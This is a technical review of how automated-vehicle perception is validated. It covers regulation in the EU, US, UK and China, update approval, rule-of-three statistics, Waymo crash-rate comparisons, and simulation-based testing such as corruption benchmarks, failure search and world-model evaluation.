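Until now, manufacturers could register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type a year under the EU's small-series scheme. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares to lift that limit, starting with automated valet parking, and adds much more concrete perception tests for it. The manufacturer specifies the smallest vulnerable road user that the car can detect and react to. Testers place an object of that size in the car's path, for example behind a curve or just past the top of a ramp, and the car must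 stop. Because the car drives at no more than 30 km/h in a car park, engineers can write down much of what perception has to do. The test still depends on the size the manufacturer chose, although the authority can demand additional conditions.

### The United States, Britain and China

The US has no comparable federal approval step. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates mainly by investigating defects once vehicles are on the road. Consumer Reports warns that a safety case could become an unreviewed self-attestation under this system, and asks for independent assessment. In its December 2024 survey, 59% of US adults strongly supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles and another 20% somewhat supported one. This suggests that the public wants perception tests, but doesn't show what those tests should contain.

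The US helped develop the global regulation. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each signatory is expected to start adopting all or part of it, or to give written notice if it cannot. For now, NHTSA's guidance on automated driving remains voluntary, and GlobalAutoRegs lists a notice of 31 July 2026 about updating it. Incident reporting is compulsory, however, and in 2026 NHTSA sought to renew the reporting programme for three years in what the US Department of Transportation calls a streamlined form. Consumer Reports wants the reports to include miles driven, because crash counts alone cannot show how safe a system is. States can add their own conditions, and California requires companies to get a permit before deploying driverless cars.

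Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a national authorisation scheme that requires vehicles to be as safe as a careful and competent human driver, a standard close to the UN's. The company behind an authorised system must make sure the vehicle continues to meet the legal test. As of June 2025, the government planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

By June 2026, China had drafted a mandatory national standard based on the global regulation and was putting it through approval, 王 (2026) reported in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*. The standard adds standardised test scenarios and separate safety baselines for different levels of automation. According to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), it will set more detailed technical requirements for Level 3 and Level 4, the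 level at which a vehicle needs no human driver within its operational design domain. A separate mandatory standard on vehicle software updates, GB 44496-2024, took effect at the start of 2026.

### When an update needs approval

In countries that apply it, UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to have a certified process for managing software updates and to check whether each update affects anything the authority approved. The EU regulation for automated vehicles requires compliance with these rules, an identification number for the approved software, and a vehicle event log that shows which version was running.

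Taylor Wessing says an update may affect an existing approval if it alters approval-relevant characteristics of the vehicle type. This is fairly easy to judge when a programmer raises the maximum speed from 50 to 60 km/h. It is harder to judge when a pedestrian detector is retrained, because its description in the approval documents can stay the same. The manufacturer can say that the function is unchanged, but only new tests can show whether the detector still finds the same pedestrians.

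UN documents differ slightly on how strictly to regulate AI updates. GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that, at a 2022 meeting of the forum's working party on automated vehicles, the carmakers' association OICA supported the working party's view that a new version of approval-relevant AI software needs approval. The forum's 2024 guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), is looser. It says AI updates should not "significantly modify" certified functions without renewed certification, so its strictness depends on what "significantly" means. The stricter view would rule out most online adaptation in practice, because a car that adjusts its own parameters while driving produces a new version with each adjustment. Both views allow a company to retrain its model offline and submit the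 result.

The EU regulation mentions continual learning in one sentence, which requires manufacturers that use "continuous learning algorithms" to document the data processing. Its other requirements are about keeping the vehicle safe. Manufacturers need processes to deal with worn sensors and new traffic scenarios, and must update vehicles if necessary, but they can choose whether to do so by retraining. The regulation sets no limit on negative flips, the cases that an old model got right and its replacement gets wrong.

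In the US, manufacturers don't need NHTSA's approval to release an update, though a defective one can lead to a recall. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN forum's working group on AI is due to submit a reference document in June 2027.

### Documentation or readable internals

Several EU documentation duties come close to requiring interpretability. Manufacturers must list all input and sensed variables and describe how each affects the system's behaviour. They must also provide a diagram showing perception and decision-making, outline the software architecture, and give evidence of how they arrived at the system's logic.

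The requirement to describe the effect of each input seems to apply at a coarser level than individual pixels, because the surrounding provisions deal with the working ranges of variables and the signals between units. A literal reading would be extraordinarily hard to satisfy for a network that receives millions of pixel values. In its spot checks, the authority assesses whether the argument for the safety concept is "understandable and logical". This test applies to the manufacturer's reasoning, so an end-to-end model could pass if the evidence about its behaviour were strong enough.

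The rules on data recording require far less than a view inside the network. An automated vehicle in the EU must log 17 kinds of occurrence, such as a collision or the start of emergency braking, with the time, position, software version and, where appropriate, the reason. The required data do not include how the perception system classified the objects around the car. Investigators of the Tempe crash could not have reconstructed the changing classifications from this log alone.

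The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes a stronger transparency duty, requiring providers of high-risk AI to ensure that the organisations deploying their systems can interpret the output. The Act as adopted does not apply this duty directly to vehicles under EU type approval, but it obliges the Commission to take such requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. So far, the Commission has not made approval of an automated vehicle conditional on the general guidance that Kuznietsov and colleagues cite.

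At a 2022 UN meeting, France's expert called transparency the basis for trust in AI and stressed the need to check that such systems work properly. NHTSA's outline of the draft global regulation lists driving performance, interaction with users, safety management, testing, the safety case and monitoring, but has no item on interpretability.

| Text | Status, December 2026 | Validation | Interpretability | Learning and updates |
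|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU 2022/1426 | Binding | Risk targets overall and per scenario; tests by the authority | Architecture, inputs and design logic documented | Regulation No. 156 applies; continuous learning documented |
| UN Regulation No. 156 | Binding where applied | Covers the update process | No requirement | Certified process; approval of relevant changes |
| US federal rules | Incident reports binding; guidance voluntary | Manufacturer certifies | No requirement | No approval in advance |
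| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Law; full scheme planned for 2027 | Careful and competent driver standard | No requirement | Continuing duty to meet the legal test |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Not yet in force | Safety case backed by several kinds of test | Not among the main published duties | Monitoring and reporting in service |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Needs national adoption | Safety case backed by several kinds of test | Not among the main published duties | Monitoring and reporting in service |
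| China's driving standard | In approval in June 2026 | Standardised scenarios | Not among the main published duties | Separate binding standard on updates |
| UN considerations on AI | Guidance | Before deployment | Not among the main recommendations | Recertify after significant changes |
| ISO 26262 | Voluntary | Against safety requirements | No requirement | Analysis of each change |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | Known and unknown hazards | No requirement | Monitoring in use |
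| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Data, model and safety argument | One property that can support the argument | Monitoring after release |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Independently assessed safety case | No requirement | Safety case kept current |

### What practitioners report

Engineers have to keep this evidence up to date as the model, data and sensors change. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* examines how that goes wrong. Two researchers in Gothenburg interviewed 13 practitioners and three academics for about an hour each between March and June 2025. They chose people in different roles at carmakers, suppliers and data-labelling firms, mostly connected to the Swedish car industry. The paper reports 13 companies but names only 11. The researchers coded the transcripts independently, with an agreement score of 0.8 (1 would be perfect), and sorted more than 800 passages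 into themes.

"Requirements debt" is the backlog that builds up when a system changes faster than its written requirements and tests. For example, engineers may add trajectory prediction to a perception system without stating how accurate it has to be. Testers then have no agreed standard for the new function, and the documents no longer describe what the system does. New sensors cause similar problems, because a camera with a different field of view may require engineers to recalibrate the fusion model and repeat earlier tests.

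When interviewees talked about transparency, they mostly meant secure data transfer and predictions that end users can understand. None of those quoted asked to inspect a network's internal representations to find faults. Engineers may see little use for such inspection, or the subject may not have come up because the interviews were about changing requirements.

The paper also finds that traceability between safety claims and a changing model is incomplete. For example, a safety case might state that the detector finds pedestrians at 60 m in the dark and cite a test of version 12, while the cars already run version 15. The claim is then unsupported unless someone has repeated the test or shown that the old result still applies. This finding is the researchers' own analysis. The interviewee they quote alongside it was discussing cybersecurity, reliability and public trust, so the study does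 not show how often such gaps occur. They recommend keeping a register of overdue tests, revising safety cases with each round of retraining, and keeping version records that link data, models and requirements. They did not test whether these measures work.

A machine-learning engineer at Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, described a practical rule that a regression in a new model is acceptable if "an improvement somewhere else" justifies it. The EU's scenario targets limit such trades. If a new detector became better at spotting cars but worse at spotting cyclists, its maker could release it only if the vehicle still posed no more risk to cyclists than a human driver would. But a vehicle that started well below that level of risk could become considerably more dangerous to cyclists and still meet the target.

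## What test sets and road miles can prove

If a vehicle must pose no more risk to cyclists than human drivers do, someone has to estimate how often it hits cyclists. Developers can count a detector's errors on recorded scenes or count crashes on the road. The worst failures are rare, so either kind of test may end without one.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. Its chance of getting through all of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is high, a clean record is unlikely, so the useful question is how high p can be before the chance of a clean record drops to 5%:

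(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, though the true rate may be far lower. The bound rises to about 4.7/n with one failure and about 7.8/n with three.

A detector that finds all 3,000 pedestrians in a test set has a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. To show a miss rate below one in a million with the same confidence, it would have to find three million pedestrians without missing any. The evidence is much weaker for small groups. If 30 of the 3,000 pedestrians use wheelchairs, the upper bound on the miss rate for wheelchair users is about 10%.

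These figures assume that each pedestrian label is a separate trial. In nuScenes, a person who stays in view for a whole scene appears in about 40 labelled frames. If the 3,000 labels came from only 75 people, a cautious count would be 75 trials, which would raise the bound from 0.1% to 4%. The true strength of the evidence is between the two, because the same person may be easy to see in one frame and half hidden in the next.

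### How many miles without a death

The same reasoning applies to miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the US research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock started from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. An automated fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the human one. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to do this.

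Reported injuries occur at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, about 70 times the rate of deaths, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet matches the human rate. Today's fleets can therefore provide strong evidence about injuries, but evidence about deaths remains limited.

Measuring a death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would need (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths to estimate the rate to within 20%. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists other estimates in the billions, including 30 billion miles from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. According to the paper, these models use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. It proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes.

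The 275 million figure also depends on what one counts. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100 miles. An operator knows only its own cars' miles and crashes, so a fair comparison counts each vehicle's involvement in a crash separately. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles in areas where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. At that rate, 2.2 per 100 million miles, the rule of three requires about 136 million miles, about half of RAND's figure.

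All these calculations assume that miles are independent, that the software stays the same and that future driving resembles past driving. None of these assumptions is quite true of a robotaxi fleet. If a city introduces a new road sign, every car may misread it in the same week. A company changes its software many times before its fleet has driven 275 million miles, and may add cities or start driving in snow.

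In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman called Waymo's statements that it was already saving lives "hype". Waymo was then giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, and he estimated that it would need around 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average human driver. Waymo has since grown so fast that his estimate no longer applies. He also objected that the calculation assumes no software update ever adds a defect, which he says "is not how things work in the real world", and this objection still applies.

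*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system-safety mailing list, defends the calculation as a check on overconfidence. If the evidence can't support a claim when nothing changes, it certainly can't when things do. But the post also calls RAND's starting point unrealistic, because it ignores everything known about a car except the miles it has driven. Nobody would put a car on the road without other grounds for confidence, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to that confidence.

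Suppose engineers are 90% sure, from earlier tests and analysis, that a car's death rate is one-tenth of the human rate, and see a 10% chance that it is twice the human rate. The car then drives 100 million miles without a death. The probability of this is about 90% at the lower rate and 11% at the higher one, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the car has the higher rate falls from 10% to about 1.4%. From the rule of three alone, the engineers could conclude only that the rate is below 3 deaths per 100 million miles, almost three times the human rate. The weak point is the initial 90%, which has to come from the rest of the safety case.

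### Why equal detection scores can hide different dangers

Even if a test set is large enough to satisfy the rule of three, the metric may not distinguish dangerous misses from less urgent ones. Suppose ten pedestrians stand at 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 m from the car. Two detectors each find eight of them and report no false alarms, so both have an average precision of 0.80. Detector A misses the two farthest people, and detector B misses the two nearest. At 30 mph, a car should already be braking for anyone in its path at 10 or 15 m, but a car relying on detector B would not be.

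The simplest remedy is to weight each pedestrian by distance. If the weight is one divided by the distance in metres, the results are very different:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians | at 80 and 90 m | at 10 and 15 m |
| Average precision | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Share found, weighted by distance | 0.93 | 0.52 |

Distance is a crude measure of danger. A car moving forward at 30 mph is no danger to someone standing 10 m behind it, but it would hit a fallen cyclist 40 m ahead in three seconds. *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2023) therefore weights objects by their distance, direction of travel and speed relative to the car. It compares nine detectors on nuScenes, and in several settings the detectors that ranked highest on the standard benchmark did not rank highest on the safety-weighted measure.

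A third approach measures how much an error would change what the car does. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a planner that outputs probabilities for where the car will be over the next few seconds. They ran it once with the true objects and once with the detector's output. The score is the difference between the two sets of probabilities, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are identical. Missing a pedestrian who would have made the planner brake raises the score a lot, while missing a parked car on a side street hardly affects it. When the researchers showed people scenes on which this metric and standard ones disagreed, they sided with the new metric 79% of the time.

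That is evidence that the metric matches human intuition, which may differ from what makes a car drive well. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) put 16 detectors into a complete driving system in the CARLA simulator and checked which detection scores best predicted how well the car drove. The nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with errors in position, size, heading, speed and other attributes, was a better predictor than average precision. Schreier and colleagues also warned against relying only on planner-based metrics.

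A planner-based metric has the same blind spots as the planner. Uber's software in Tempe did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. A planner with that flaw might choose the same path whether or not the detector had found the woman by the road, and the metric would count missing her as harmless. Weighting errors by distance or collision risk avoids this problem, but somebody has to choose the weights. It seems sensible to report several such scores alongside the raw list of close-range misses. None of these measures covers situations that are missing from the test set.

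### What Waymo's crash record shows

A fleet on public roads meets situations that nobody selected for a test set. Waymo has by far the largest public record, having driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its safety data hub compares its crashes on surface streets with those of human drivers in the same places, regardless of fault. Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. Its rate of crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed was also 82% lower. Its rate of crashes with a serious injury or death was 95% lower, with about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

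Three is a small number, but it is far enough below 58 to be informative. Under the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, a count of 3 gives a 95% range for the reduction of roughly 85% to 99%. The same calculation for the main types of injury crash, treating the human benchmark as exact, gives these ranges:

| Type of injury crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
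|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–99.7% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| One vehicle rear-ending another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

The latest peer-reviewed version of this analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), applied the same methods to fewer miles, 56.7 million, and again found the largest reduction at intersections. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all companies that report to the federal government. It cannot measure crash rates because it uses no mileage data, but the mix it finds is consistent with the reductions at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes.

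These comparisons are difficult because companies and human drivers report crashes differently. Until June 2025, companies had to tell NHTSA about almost any contact, even a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police. Waymo compensates by adjusting the human injury rate upward. The IIHS researchers instead read the companies' crash descriptions one by one. Starting with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024, they removed duplicates and incidents that were not crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. For each of the remaining 736, they judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They kept the 159 that met this test, of which 64 involved driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles.

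By this count, Waymo's crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% range of 0.25 to 0.40. The judgments were subjective, but the researchers counted every "maybe" against the automated cars. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo was the only company to publish its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for its competitors.

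The two analyses differ most on San Francisco, where the IIHS researchers found 35% fewer crashes and Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Part of the gap comes from comparing different kinds of crash, since the IIHS figure for injury crashes alone works out at about 76%. Much of the rest comes from the benchmarks for human drivers in the city, which are 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's analysis and 1.27 in the IIHS study. Under-reporting cannot explain this difference, because the two benchmarks almost match in Phoenix and Los Angeles once the IIHS figures are corrected for unreported crashes. Geography is a more likely cause, because Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense streets where its cars drive most, while IIHS used the whole urban area. Waymo's approach seems fairer for this purpose, but its current injury crash rate in San Francisco, 0.67 per million miles,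 is about half of even the lower IIHS benchmark.

Benchmark errors can also make Waymo look worse. In July 2026, Nessen (2026) reported on a Hunter College analysis that found Waymo had more serious crashes per mile than New York's for-hire cars. The researchers later retracted the analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data on for-hire crashes.

Insurance claims provide another check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property-damage claims were 88% lower and bodily-injury claims 92% lower than for human drivers in general. Compared with people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The second comparison largely answers the objection that Waymo benefits from being compared with old cars, though the human group still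 includes drunk and distracted drivers. In *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, Washington (2026) reports that the US insurers' association NAMIC says insurers still need credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before they can price automated miles differently.

Injuries fell partly because many of the cars had nobody inside to hurt, not because of driving skill alone. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample, 31 were empty. Empty cars cannot explain the lower number of injured pedestrians and cyclists, or the drop in airbag deployments.

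Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately and says it has not yet driven far enough to test for a difference in them. At the rate in the IIHS data, human drivers would have had about six fatal involvements over 271 million miles. One fatal involvement would be significantly fewer at the 95% level, but two would not. IIHS found none in the 50 million miles it studied, where human drivers would have had about one.

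### What crashes reveal about perception

Waymo's cars had 7 pedestrian injury crashes, compared with an expected 93. A car that rarely hits anyone must usually detect people in time, so this record is evidence that Waymo's perception works on the streets where it drives, and stronger evidence than any average precision score. The IIHS researchers also found that Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers, although that figure is based on only two crashes.

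The crash record doesn't show how much of a car's safety is due to perception. Suppose a detector regularly finds pedestrians a second late, but the planner keeps the car slow enough near pavements that the delay never causes a crash. The crash count would stay low until someone raised the speed or reused the detector with a planner that left smaller safety margins. Detailed maps and remote staff who advise the car in confusing situations can hide perception errors in the same way.

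Crash counts are even less informative about false alarms. Rear-end crashes have the smallest reduction in the table, and in most of those that IIHS examined, another vehicle hit the automated one. Some of these may have begun with phantom braking, and inattentive drivers behind the automated vehicle probably caused others, but the totals don't separate the two. Investigators can tell which happened in a single crash if the operator has kept the perception output, as in Tempe. The NTSB is now investigating a Waymo car that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. Investigators may learn more about the detector from that case than from several million uneventful miles.

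Even a fleet this large meets rare hazards too seldom to show that it handles them reliably. If cars meet a certain hazard once every 10 million miles, Waymo's fleet would have met it about 27 times. Even if the fleet handled all 27 safely, the rule of three would only show that its failure rate for that hazard is below about 11%. Waymo's record also includes almost no driving in snow, and the company leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has driven too little on them.

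In a new city, evidence about injuries builds up fairly quickly. After 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, Waymo had about 7 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 56. It had no serious-injury crashes there, which its data hub lists as a 100% reduction. But human drivers would have had only about two, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time. Waymo's own injury rate varies much less between cities than the human benchmarks do, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. Waymo quotes Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan, who thinks this kind of consistency strengthens the conclusions. It is a reason to expect similar results in another warm American city, but it is little help in predicting how safe the cars would be in Oslo in January.

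Road miles are harder to use for judging new software. Waymo combines all its releases because splitting the data would weaken each comparison, and it notes that recent miles dominate the total. More than a third of the 271 million miles date from the first half of 2026. The average could still hide a harmful update. If a new version doubled the rate of pedestrian injuries from Waymo's current 7 in 271 million miles, it would cause on average one extra injury in almost 40 million miles, which takes the fleet over two months to drive at its recent pace. To catch such a regression, a developer has to look for it in the perception output.

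Waymo uses its crash statistics to check, after a release, whether its pre-release review worked, not to decide whether the release is safe enough. Its results therefore give only limited support to the argument for judging by results alone. Waymo still considers driverless miles irreplaceable, because simulation and human supervisors can "unconsciously smooth over" new situations.

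## Searching for failures in simulation and proving limits on error

Developers can test a perception system on rare hazards without waiting for them to occur on the road, for example by adding fog to recorded sensor data or simulating a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. They can also try to prove that perception errors below a certain size cannot make the car leave its lane. Each approach relies on an assumption about real roads that has to be checked separately.

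### Degrading the input

A corruption benchmark starts with labelled recordings, adds a disturbance and measures how far average precision falls. The objects stay where they were, so the original labels still apply. According to *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025), the KITTI-C benchmark applies 27 kinds of corruption to camera and lidar data at five levels of severity. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists similar benchmarks for other datasets, including nuScenes-C, Waymo-C and Robo3D.

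*Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) describes how these disturbances work. Simulated fog alters the camera image, weakens the lidar returns and deletes lidar points at a rate that depends on their distance. Rain deletes points at random and shifts others, while snow adds false ones. Night changes only the camera image, because lidar supplies its own light. The software imitates sensor faults by blacking out a camera, switching off the lidar or removing some of its beams.

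Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, used real bad weather instead. They trained five camera detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from one dataset, BDD100K, and tested them on images from another, ACDC:

| Condition | Test images | Loss of mAP compared with clear weather |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 490 | 0–3% |
| Rain | 1,661 | 19–35% |
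| Snow | 496 | 16–24% |
| Night | 487 | 50–63% |

The night result depends heavily on a few vehicles. YOLO11m, the best of the five in clear weather, lost 22% of its average precision for cars at night but 91% for trucks. The night images contained only 22 trucks, and the model found five. Because mAP gives every class equal weight, buses and trucks account for almost three-quarters of YOLO11m's night-time drop in mAP, although they make up less than 3% of the labelled objects. The study also has no clear-weather images from ACDC, so differences in camera and streets may explain some of each loss.

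Ranking detectors by relative loss can also favour one that scores lower in bad weather. Faster R-CNN, an older design, kept 80% of its clear-weather score on average, the largest share of the five detectors. But YOLO11m scored higher in bad weather, at 0.51 against 0.45, because its clear-weather score was much higher.

Vassilev and colleagues at NIST tested whether detectors recognize a stop sign early enough for a car to brake. They simulated a car approaching the sign at 30 mph in CARLA and used five detectors, all trained on general photographs. The detectors' average confidence had to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 m from the sign, its stopping distance on dry asphalt. The first 972 scenarios combined three levels of each of five weather and light settings with four levels of occlusion. Another 1,056 used more extreme weather and more kinds of obstruction, including graffiti.

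Many scenarios went well, but the researchers describe eight failures in detail. In one, a parked ambulance hid part of the sign in clear weather. Confidence was almost zero at the stopping distance and did not pass 0.75 until the car was about 13.5 m away. In another, also in good weather, the researchers had changed the sign's colour, contrast and texture, and confidence fell from about 0.65 to 0.15 as the car approached. The test was lenient in rain because it kept the dry-road stopping distance.

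They also made two drives in a real car, with a person standing in front of the sign. At 25 mph, all five detectors missed the sign at the stopping distance of 19 m. The researchers use disagreement between detectors as a warning, but here the detectors showed almost no disagreement because all five were wrong in the same way. At 10 mph, the detectors found the sign early, then briefly lost it at about 10 m.

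Fog was one of the two most damaging weather settings in CARLA, but real fog barely affected the detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested. The studies used different objects and training data, so they don't directly contradict each other. But Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that CARLA simplifies weather, and simulated fog may be harder or easier for a network than real fog.

In a safety case, degradation tests can help set the limits of the operational design domain, such as the visibility below which the car must stop driving. The argument for those limits fails if artificial disturbances affect the network differently from real ones. Developers can check this against recordings such as the DENSE dataset from northern Europe, which includes real fog with visibility between 20 and 100 m.

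### How a search chooses the next scene

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. With ten levels of each weather setting instead of three, the first NIST set would have grown from 972 scenarios to 400,000. A search algorithm concentrates the available runs on scenes likely to cause failures.

Engineers first describe a scene with a few numbers, such as the pedestrian's walking speed, the moment they step out and the density of the fog. The simulator runs the scene and returns a score, for instance the smallest gap between car and pedestrian, where zero means a collision. In a method called Bayesian optimisation, the algorithm then fits a statistical model to the scores so far. For any untried scene, this model predicts the gap and gives the uncertainty of the prediction. A common rule is to subtract twice the uncertainty from the predicted gap and run the scene with the lowest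 result:

| Scene | Predicted gap | Uncertainty | Gap minus twice the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 m | 0.2 m | 1.6 m |
| B | 3.0 m | 1.5 m | 0.0 m |
| C | 6.0 m | 1.0 m | 4.0 m |

The algorithm runs scene B. Scene A has a smaller predicted gap, but the model already gives A a fairly high probability of ending safely. If the gap in B turns out to be 0.8 m, the model lowers the gaps it predicts for similar scenes, and the search moves towards those scenes. Other algorithms make small changes to the worst scenes found so far, or train a second network to control the pedestrian in ways that make the car fail.

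### From a biased sample to a failure rate

A search produces far more failures than ordinary driving would, so developers cannot read a failure rate directly from its results. If they know how likely the test was to include each scene, they can correct for the bias with a method called importance sampling:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over all failed scenes x

Here N is the number of test scenes, p(x) is the probability of scene x on the road and q(x) is its probability in the test.

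Suppose a van hides a pedestrian in 1 of every 10,000 scenes on the road, but in 500 of 1,000 test scenes. The car fails in 100 of those 500 scenes and in none of the other 500, so the raw failure rate is 10%. But hidden pedestrians are 5,000 times as common in the test as on the road, so each failure gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated failure rate on the road is 100 × 0.0002/1,000, or 2 failures in 100,000 scenes.

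This estimate is least reliable for the ordinary scenes. Each has a weight of about 2, so a single failure among them would have raised the estimate about a hundredfold. By the rule of three, 500 ordinary scenes without a failure only show that their failure rate is below 0.6%, which is 300 times the estimate. Developers also have to know how often vans hide pedestrians in real traffic. If it happens in one scene out of 1,000, the risk is ten times higher.

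An algorithm that always runs the most promising scene doesn't provide the probabilities q(x) that the formula needs. Developers can instead use the search to learn where failures cluster, then draw a random sample mostly from that region.

### Replay and closed-loop simulation

In an open-loop test, developers replay recorded sensor data and compare the perception output with the correct answer. The output has no effect on later frames. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian for one second. In the recording, the car braked, so the following frames show the pedestrian at a safe distance, and the detector finds the pedestrian again.

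In closed-loop simulation, the perception system's output controls the car. An error can therefore change where the car goes, and the simulator has to produce what the sensors would record from the new position. This shows whether the error leads to a crash, but it requires sensor data that no real car collected.

Developers have three main ways to produce such data. Some simulators, such as CARLA, use hand-built 3D graphics. Others reconstruct a scene from a recorded drive and render it from nearby viewpoints. The newest use world models, networks that generate video or lidar data in response to the car's actions.

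### How closely simulated sensors match real ones

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) defines the reality gap as the difference between something simulated and its real counterpart, which can concern sensor data, other road users or software timing. Engineers at several companies said in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) that a simulator good enough for testing a planner may be unsuitable for testing perception, which depends on shadows, reflections and materials.

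The simplest measurements compare images. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) used a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. Purely simulated camera images scored 0.21 against real ones, while images from a mixed-reality set-up, which combines real and virtual elements, scored 0.93. The distances were only 40 to 120 cm, so these figures may not apply to full-size roads.

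The similarity between simulated and real images matters only if it affects the network's output. *SaLF* (2025) therefore ran the same driving software on real and simulated versions of 187 highway sequences and compared the detections, forecasts and planned paths. *DriveE2E* (2025) reports that a detector's performance drops between real and simulated data, mainly because the sensor data differ. It also notes that similar drops occur between real datasets from cars with different sensors, so simulation may not cause the whole drop.

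Even when a network gives the same output for a real image and its synthetic copy, it may rely on different features in each. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, give the example of a steering network that relies on lane edges in the real image and on odd patterns in the sky in the synthetic one. Tests on the synthetic image would then reveal little about how the network uses lane edges.

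To look for such cases, they searched for a small change to each image that would shift the network's output by a set amount, and took the changed areas as the evidence the network relied on. They tested three networks on 96 real images, each with synthetic versions from ten image generators. In 426 of the 2,880 comparisons (15%), the synthetic version looked faithful and gave a similar output, but the evidence differed. These judgments come from rankings within the benchmark, so the percentage is not an estimate for other simulators. A second method of locating the evidence also ranked the generators differently for two of the three networks.

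### Can a generated world test a car?

A world model used as a simulator is a learned network, so it needs validation too. World models learn mostly from recordings of ordinary driving, but a car under test may do things that the human drivers in those recordings rarely did. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) adds that these models reproduce visual patterns from their training data and do not compute outcomes from the laws of physics.

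*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of evidence. At the first, the simulated video only has to look plausible. At the second, the simulated world must respond to the car's actions, and at the third it must respond correctly, within stated conditions and for a stated time. At the fourth, developers must be able to tell the simulator's failures from the car's. A pass in simulation would count as safety evidence only at the fifth level, where results in simulation have been shown to match results on the road.

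They applied the lower levels to two public models, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025, with 400 clips from nuScenes:

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from real video (lower is better) | 151 | 159 |
| Videos showing the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average error in the car's path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Time for which average error stays within half a lane | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

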